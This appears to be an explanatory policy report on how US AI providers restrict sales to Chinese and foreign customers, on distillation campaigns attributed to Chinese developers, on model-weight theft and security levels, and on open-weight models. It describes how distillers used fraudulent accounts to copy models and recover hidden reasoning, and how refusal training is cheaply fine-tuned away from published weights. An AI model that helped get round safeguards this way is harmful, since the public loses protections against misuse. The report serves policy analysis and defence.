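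Three imaginary customers in Singapore show how the two rules work. The first is a subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese company on the Pentagon's 1260H list. A location rule lets it buy access because it is in Singapore, but Anthropic's rule excludes it because its owner is Chinese. The 1260H listing affects neither result. Anthropic would refuse the subsidiary even if the Pentagon had never accused its parent of anything and the subsidiary designed mobile games and had no contact with any army.

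The second customer is a joint venture owned 40% by a Chinese company and 60% by a Singaporean one. It passes the location rule too. The Chinese stake is also below Anthropic's 50% line, but that line is only one example of the control that Anthropic prohibits. If the Singaporean company runs the business, the joint venture should qualify. If the 60% belonged instead to dozens of small investors who rarely vote, and the Chinese company appointed the chief executive, the Chinese company would control the business with its 40%, and Anthropic's wording seems to exclude that.

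To find out, Anthropic would need the shareholders' agreement as well as a list of owners. The Pentagon has a similar problem with its ban on buying from companies that listed firms control. Cleary notes that the ban uses the definition of control in the American rules on foreign investment, under which a dominant minority stake can count as control.

Indirect ownership is harder to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the Singapore customer. Multiplying the two shares gives the Chinese company 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36% of the customer, which is below the 50% threshold. But the Chinese company can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the customer's other owners, so the Chinese company controls the customer in practice. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether to multiply shares or count control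 at each step. Counting control fits the rule's purpose better, because a Chinese parent could otherwise get below 50% by adding another company to the chain.

The third customer is an independent reseller, a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owners that buys access and sells it on. It passes both the location rule and the ownership rule, but its own customers might not, and the AI company may never see who they are. Selling to Alibaba's Singapore office gets around the ownership rule but not the location rule, while selling to an office in Hangzhou gets around both. The AI company can forbid such sales in its contract, but it then has to rely on the reseller to check who the buyers are and who owns them.

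A provider that restricts sales based on ownership still has to identify the buyer. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, gave its employees corporate accounts for Anthropic's Claude through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. They said that Chinese companies had also accessed Anthropic's tools through cloud providers. In July 2026 Anthropic announced measures to close some of these gaps.

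### Microsoft's sales in China

A large reseller may also have its own policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both decline to sell their models to companies in China, but Microsoft's unusual partnership with OpenAI lets it decide for itself. Microsoft sells OpenAI's GPT models in China, though not Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft’s biggest AI customer*. OpenAI's location rule is therefore less restrictive than it seems, because a company in Beijing that OpenAI turns away can ask Microsoft for the same models.

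A single Chinese customer may be worth more to an American AI supplier than one of the Pentagon's best-known AI contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026) reports, citing sources, that ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with OpenAI had a ceiling of $200 million in total. The comparison is rough, because the ByteDance figure includes ordinary cloud services and the money goes to Microsoft first.

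Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told staff in July 2025 that AI revenue from the company's Azure cloud was growing faster in China than anywhere else. AI revenue there had roughly tripled in a year, after rising by 400% the year before. That is roughly a fifteenfold increase in two years, though the starting amount may have been small.

Tencent is another significant buyer, along with Ant and the delivery company Meituan, according to The Edge Singapore. So at least one company on the 1260H list has had two lawful ways to get OpenAI's models, directly through Singapore and through Microsoft. Most of the Chinese customers' spending supports their business outside China, according to The Standard's *Microsoft powers ByteDance and other Chinese tech giants with AI models*. That spending is more likely to have an ordinary commercial purpose. The purpose of the rest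 is less clear, and a programmer in Beijing who learns to build better software for TikTok's foreign users can apply the same skills to domestic work.

### Foreign governments as customers

American companies also sell AI directly to foreign governments, with Washington's encouragement. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, through which it offers to help governments build data centres on their own territory and to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. In return, OpenAI expects partner countries to invest in Stargate, its programme of giant data centres. Later that month OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle were to operate it.

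President Trump made such exports national policy in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order required the Commerce Department to set up a programme for "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data centres with data systems, models, security measures and finished applications. Groups of companies propose the packages and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and other federal financing, but the companies still have to comply with export controls.

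Rules based on location or ownership don't keep a friendly country's army from buying these models. The limits on military use come from the provider's usage policy and whatever the customer negotiates. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services to develop or use weapons and require its approval for national security or intelligence work, so a foreign intelligence agency could become a customer if OpenAI agreed. Anthropic's looser policy for the Pentagon shows that a government with enough bargaining power can also get different terms.

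It is hard to define what counts as passing access on to others. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers to sell or transfer their API keys, the codes that identify a paying account, but let them build the model into their own products and offer those to others, which is the main reason businesses buy API access. A ministry could lawfully build an assistant for its staff and contractors, and one of those contractors might also work for a Chinese company. The provider sees requests from the ministry's account and may not know who typed them.

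The Gulf is a difficult case because its governments do business with both the United States and China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, members of Congress raised concerns about the Emirati company's links to Chinese firms. The deal included a binding security agreement, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. This is a stronger safeguard than standard terms of service because a breach would damage G42's relations with a government as well as with a supplier.

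The supplier's control also depends on who runs the servers. If an American company operates the model in Abu Dhabi, it can see signs of misuse and end the service, much as it could from a data centre in Texas. If the customer runs its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, the supplier loses that control. Even when the American company runs the servers, the weights may be stored in a foreign country, where the host government could send police to seize them.

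### Do these sales create dependence or spread military capability?

Supporters of the export programme argue that other countries will buy AI from someone, and that the United States is better off if they don't buy it from China. A government that has built its data centres around American chips and its public services around American models would find switching expensive. Washington could then influence which Chinese companies that government works with, and could threaten to withhold upgrades. A full package creates more dependence than a model alone, because a customer can replace a model far more easily than a data centre.

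Critics can reply that the buyer gets the capability immediately, while the seller's influence depends on the buyer having no alternative supplier. An army that uses an American model to analyse satellite images or find flaws in software becomes more capable against its neighbours as well as against America's rivals, and it keeps what it has made and learned even if the supplier later stops the service.

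Both effects can occur in the same sale, and their balance depends partly on how long the customer would take to switch. The Pentagon took more than half a year to replace Claude on classified systems, and a smaller government might need longer. But if that government could move to an open-weight Chinese model only months behind, a cutoff would cause disruption rather than lasting harm. The threat of a cutoff would be stronger if it covered spare parts and new chips for the data centre, because the customer could not download those.

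The argument from dependence is much weaker for sales to China's own technology companies. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Ant all train their own models. When The Standard reported on Microsoft's Chinese customers, an Ant spokesperson responded that the company develops its own models, though Ant had an obvious reason to play down its use of foreign ones. If an American supplier cuts off a company that has a working model of its own, the company loses some quality but keeps operating.

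## How can a rival copy a model without permission?

A rival can copy a model without permission by distillation, which needs only the model's answers, or by stealing its weights. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It gathers thousands of broken programs and asks a stronger model, called the teacher, to repair each one. It runs the repaired programs, throws out the ones that still fail and keeps the rest as training examples. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

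The developer then trains the weaker model, called the student, on these examples. A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and it gives each possible next token a probability. If the teacher's answer has *T* tokens, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum

−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ), with *t* running up to *T*,

where each *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher chose, given the question and the tokens before it. The sum is zero only if the student was certain of every token in advance, so reducing it makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The calculation uses the teacher's text and nothing from inside the teacher.

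Last, to see whether the student improved, the developer tests it on broken programs it has not seen and compares the score with the one from before training. To find out whether using the teacher was worthwhile, the developer would also need a second copy of the student, trained at the same cost without a teacher.

CNAS also describes developers using a strong model to remove errors from training data, or to grade a student model's own attempts so that the student learns from the grades. Almost any model can check a sum, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language.

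The most valuable text to copy is often the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because it shows the student model how to reach that answer. Many American developers hide or summarise this reasoning, and several of the campaigns described below were attempts to recover it.

### Style, skill and general ability

A model trained on another model's answers can learn to sound like it without becoming nearly as capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the trained models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well.

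Narrow skills carry over much better, especially when the student is trained on the teacher's reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model into a smaller one made by Alibaba, using about 800,000 examples. The student scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest for American school pupils. When DeepSeek instead trained the same smaller model by trial and error, without a teacher, it scored only 47%. Nobody objects to this case because DeepSeek owned the teacher, but outsiders have no such comparison for the disputed cases. According to CNAS, the research group Epoch AI also found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks in some publicly available distilled models.

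Whether a student model picks up general ability from its teacher matters most for military uses, because few developers would need to ask the teacher about weapons if the student could gain that ability indirectly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research suggesting that distilling a frontier model can help the student achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to better reasoning, which it says improves performance on nearly every task, including those the copier didn't target. This is plausible, but the report gives no test scores, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

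The copy does not inherit the teacher model's safeguards. Some of them are separate programs that monitor the provider's traffic, and the copier never receives those programs. The teacher also refuses some requests, but a developer who wants useful training examples has no reason to keep the refusals.

### The cases made public in 2026

In a memo to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

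Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

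Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions. It matched internet addresses and request details to the developers, in some cases to named staff, and other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

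Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not name anyone. In April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, and OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba the same month.

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the daily averages in the last column (each total divided by the number of days) are a fairer comparison.

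| Developer | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

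The total is about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February figure, though some of the increase may come from better detection. The exchanges served different purposes. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their paying customers' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work and saved exchanges for training.

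Of the remaining two developers, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a resale service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect what its customers typed and received.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models. On the Chinese state's role, they wrote only that the distillation campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness".

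### How China and the companies responded

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry said they were groundless, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened "resolute countermeasures", according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

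When Washington accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released on 16 July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had done so and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the second matters as a defence only if the first is false. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the ministry did not address the allegations against each company or the account of how they routed their requests.

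The argument that everyone distils is partly right, as the accusers accept. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The objection also extends to how American AI companies got their training data. They trained their models on books, articles and pictures without asking the people who made them, and CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and publishers are suing them for it. It isn't obvious why a chatbot's answers deserve more protection than those works.

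The accusation is strongest where it concerns deception. Anthropic describes the use of false identities, stolen credit cards and API keys taken from legitimate customers, which would be wrong even if training on a model's answers were acceptable. SenseTime's purchase of ready-made transcripts looks much more like American companies' use of other people's text.

Just Security argues that the American government should act mainly because copied capabilities could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services through military-civil fusion. The risk would be the same if a Chinese company had obtained every answer from the model lawfully through a subsidiary in Singapore.

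Anthropic also has a stake in being believed, because it competes with the companies it accuses and used its February announcement to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. OpenAI, Google and the three agencies have reported similar campaigns, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data.

### Making copying harder

A single request from a distiller usually looks ordinary, so providers look for patterns across many accounts, such as huge numbers of similar questions about one skill, or payment details and network addresses that connect supposedly separate customers. They can then block requests, close accounts or ask customers to prove who they are.

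No provider sees all of a distiller's requests. CNAS explains that a distiller can spread them over several companies, including cloud services that resell the same models. Amazon's cloud business promises customers that it will not share their inputs or the model's answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little or none of what people ask Claude there. Dropping that promise would hurt the honest businesses it protects.

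The three agencies also advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, without telling the suspect. The Next Web objected that some suspects will be innocent and will get worse answers without knowing it. This could harm customers who rely on the model to check code or summarise medical papers.

Copiers can turn to another company's models when one company's are well protected. Z.ai tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

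### How much does Chinese progress depend on distillation?

The American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy. They also challenged the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek allegedly took from other models.

CNAS reaches a similar conclusion from the amount of text involved. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model imitates good answers. CNAS divides Lambert's total among the three companies and finds that each share is far larger than 6.4 billion tokens.

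The companies took unequal shares. At Lambert's rate, an exchange averaged roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The comparison works for MiniMax and Moonshot, and would work for DeepSeek's much larger campaign in July, but the February figures don't show that DeepSeek's success depended on Claude.

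CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to go to this trouble unless it helped them. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that the companies find distillation worthwhile, but weaker evidence of how far behind they would be without it, since a company will use a cheap method even if it saves only a few weeks.

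Isolating the effect of copied data on a Chinese frontier model would require training the model twice, with and without that data. CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies has the materials to do this, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that those skills are easier to copy or that Chinese developers worked harder on them because customers pay for them.

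The length of China's lag is similarly ambiguous evidence of copying. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House committee on China, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Distillation would produce a steady lag, because a copier can't start until a model is released, but a capable developer with fewer chips might lag by about as much without copying. The average also includes 2023 and most of 2024, before the earliest campaigns in the agencies' account.

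Computing power matters as well. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore had a large supply of rented computing power and, if Anthropic is right, of Claude's answers. Outsiders cannot tell how good K3 would have been with only one of them.

### Why GLM-5.5 is late

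Some of the best evidence of copying comes from a delay at Z.ai. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a story carried by The Business Times. One of them said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

According to the same story, a shortage of computing power could delay the model further. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new American rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was already behind. An older chip shortage could still have contributed, since the source only partly blamed the safeguards.

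Moonshot also faces safeguards against copying and the possible loss of computing power. A person familiar with the company said that safeguards had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Losing all access to foreign data centres could cause a larger delay. The time between Moonshot's major models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in about the middle of 2027. Z.ai is less exposed to this risk because it has partly opened its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

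These accounts rest on very few anonymous people. Still, the claim about safeguards is awkward for an insider to make, because safeguards against distillation can slow only companies that distil, and Beijing denies that Chinese companies do. The delay has also been short so far. On 23 November Z.ai released a stopgap, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Distillation seems to save these companies time and money, but they can make slower progress without it.

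### Stealing the weights

Distillation works only if the copier can get answers from the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. To copy such a model, a rival would have to steal the weights by breaking into the company's computers or finding an employee willing to help.

Stealing a model transfers all of its abilities, because they are stored in the same set of numbers. A rival that distills the model gets only an approximation of the skills it thought to ask about, plus any others that carry over from them. A thief also gets abilities that nobody has tested yet, and can read the reasoning that the provider hides from customers. The thief still needs powerful chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it.

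GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, or weights. If each is stored in one byte, a model of that size fills 3 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second could copy in under seven hours. A developer can defend against this by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, the same theft would take about nine months, giving security staff much longer to notice.

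Nevo and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for such defences in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Each level is defined by the attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals who attack whatever looks easy. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states' hackers, and level 5 should withstand most of those states' top-priority operations.

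Levels 4 and 5 are the relevant ones for a model with military value. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for its model weights, including limits on outgoing data, but did not claim to reach either level. It said the measures were designed against sophisticated attackers who do not work for states, so at that time it did not promise to stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

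The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with taking trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. This is the best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets. The secrets described the chips and software in Google's data centres and would help a rival train its own models, but they did not include a finished one.

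Weights have leaked without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA large language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online, where anyone could download them.

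## What changes when a model's weights are published?

Within months of the LLaMA leak, Meta began publishing the weights of new Llama models itself. A developer loses the same powers over a model whether the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

Once a model's weights are published, users no longer need the developer's API, so the developer can't refuse customers, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. If it discovers after release that the model gives dangerous help, it can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep using it.

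### Removing the refusals

The model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are published. During training, the developer shows the model examples of dangerous questions followed by refusals, so that a refusal becomes the most likely answer. Someone with the weights can reverse this by fine-tuning the model on similar questions followed by full answers. This takes little training because the model already learned about chemistry and hacking in pre-training, and the fine-tuning only has to stop it from refusing.

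The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, takes a few thousand dollars of computing. For a model that cost $300 million to develop, $3,000 would be 1/100,000 of the development cost.

The release of GLM-5.3 shows how little a publisher can do to prevent misuse once a model's weights are public. Its developer, Z.ai, presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A month after the weights were published, Anthropic researchers reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer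 and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and accuses it of copying Claude, so it has a motive to find fault. But AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models.

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights still needs the computers to run it. GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes to run, which KIberblick calls a brutal hurdle for ordinary users. An army can easily afford a machine that can run one copy, but running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre full of advanced chips. Limits on chips therefore still have some effect after the weights are published.

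### What a licence can do

Developers usually publish weights under a licence, which may forbid some uses. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue over a breach, so it works best against people the developer can identify and take to court. It is easy to enforce against an American defence contractor, which has lawyers who check licences, assets that a court can seize and employees who might report a breach.

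A developer would find it very hard to enforce its licence against a foreign army that runs the model on its own network. The developer probably won't find out. If it does, it can terminate the licence, but the model will keep working. American law shields foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order the People's Liberation Army to delete the model.

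A ban on military use is more likely to stop friendly armies from using the model than hostile ones. It doesn't stop a state that is willing to work in secret, but it can discourage a foreign company with overseas customers from advertising a weapon built on the model. It also gives hosting sites a reason to remove modified copies made for armies.

Hays (2024) reported in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* that Meta at first prohibited military work with Llama and later declared it acceptable. The company opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. By then, researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model despite the ban.

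Meta's decision gave the Pentagon's contractors permission to use weights that anyone could already download. The earlier restriction had held back only law-abiding users. Any advantage over other armies had to come from what the contractors added, such as military data, better computers or more skilled engineers. Hays found that most of the Pentagon's generative AI work at the time consisted of small projects and tests.

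Commercial terms are easier to enforce. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A big American company that ignored such a term would risk a lawsuit at home.

### How far behind are open models?

Chinese developers now publish the strongest open-weight models, and their models are also the most widely used. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* cites a finding by a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax dominate the worldwide rankings on Hugging Face, which hosts weights, and OpenRouter, which gives access to many models.

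The latest measurement of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models released at different times.

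| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend. A model's lag also grows by a day every day after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, came out on 4 November and was 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, so American open models trail Chinese ones by about three months.

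The gap is wider in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 leads the open models on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index but is six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models have since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

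A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. By Z.ai's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding security flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It was behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. A defender who only wants to find and repair flaws might not notice any gap.

General indexes may make the gap between open and closed models look too small. Raschka counts only public models and notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as data analysis and graphic design. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open ones struggled even with those. The test was small, with one attempt per task and every task from one organization, but it is closer to the staff work of a military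 headquarters than most benchmarks.

Comparisons across several years are weaker still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to judge all past models by one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its time. Open models have become far more useful even if they are no closer to the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues point out that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic so much money.

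### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings and stated that the investigation had begun in April. The chairs focused on the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

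Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

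Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models, and a ban on payments to Alibaba would not affect Airbnb.

The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to trace than radio masts, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

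The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of switching, at least so far. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That is about as long as the Pentagon needed to replace Claude on classified systems, and much less time than removing Huawei's equipment took.

China's leverage over these companies is also limited. Beijing cannot switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The chairs have a stronger case about future versions. They cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would leave companies using models that slowly become outdated. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

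The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several:

- an American programme to build open-weight models
- a standard for where models come from
- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure

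The ban would depend on the bill of materials, because a federal agency can't exclude a renamed Qwen model from a contractor's software unless it knows the model is there.

Chinese industry experts had already dismissed the investigation in August as politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The experts have a point about costs, since the chairs themselves say that no American developer yet matches Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the report, but Ergo still scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

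### The case for publishing

Armies have reasons to want open models. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a pre-2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares AI to military hardware. When the US Army chose a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder did not offer full access to the technical data that other companies would need to maintain the aircraft. An army that uses a closed model has a similar problem, because only the developer can retrain it. With an open model, several contractors can compete to retrain it, and the army can run it on its own computers without trusting the developer with its data.

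The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made the argument for open models more popular. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026), a retired US Army major general, argues that closed systems give a few private companies an effective veto over how the United States uses AI. Dees wants open models that the government and its closest allies can inspect, alter and deploy without outside permission.

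But although an army needs the weights to get this control, the developer doesn't have to publish them. When the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or shut the model down. A contract could go further and let the Pentagon retrain the model or hand it to another contractor for maintenance. CSIS doubts that closed developers would agree to this. Still, a government could pay for a model and share the weights only with its allies, which Dees's proposal would allow. Publication is cheaper for the army because civilian users share the cost and outsiders improve the model for free.

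Outsiders can also look for faults in a model once its weights are published. CSIS expects wide access to weights to help researchers find vulnerabilities and explain why models make things up. How much they can learn depends on what else the developer releases. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers also release the code and training data, from models that are only open-weight. Researchers who have only the weights can test how a model behaves, but they can't inspect its training data. They also can't find a hidden fault by reading trillions of numbers, as they might by reading ordinary code.

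Another argument for publishing weights is that allied governments can run a downloaded American model without fearing an American cutoff. Washington gives up some leverage, but American models might gain more users, whose engineers would learn to build on them instead of on Chinese models. CSIS asked whether Chinese open models would fill the gap if American ones left the market. Chinese models have since taken the lead, even though the United States has not banned publishing weights.

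### Does withholding a model deny rivals anything?

The case against publishing a model's weights is that it gives adversaries the model permanently. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have cut off access by closing an account.

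Keeping a model closed prevents less when rivals can already download a comparable one. When Amazon published Ergo, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been free to download for four weeks and scored 337 on Raschka's scale, compared with Ergo's 323. Foreign armies probably gained very little from Ergo that they could not already get from Kimi. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, American companies would have had one fewer alternative to Qwen.

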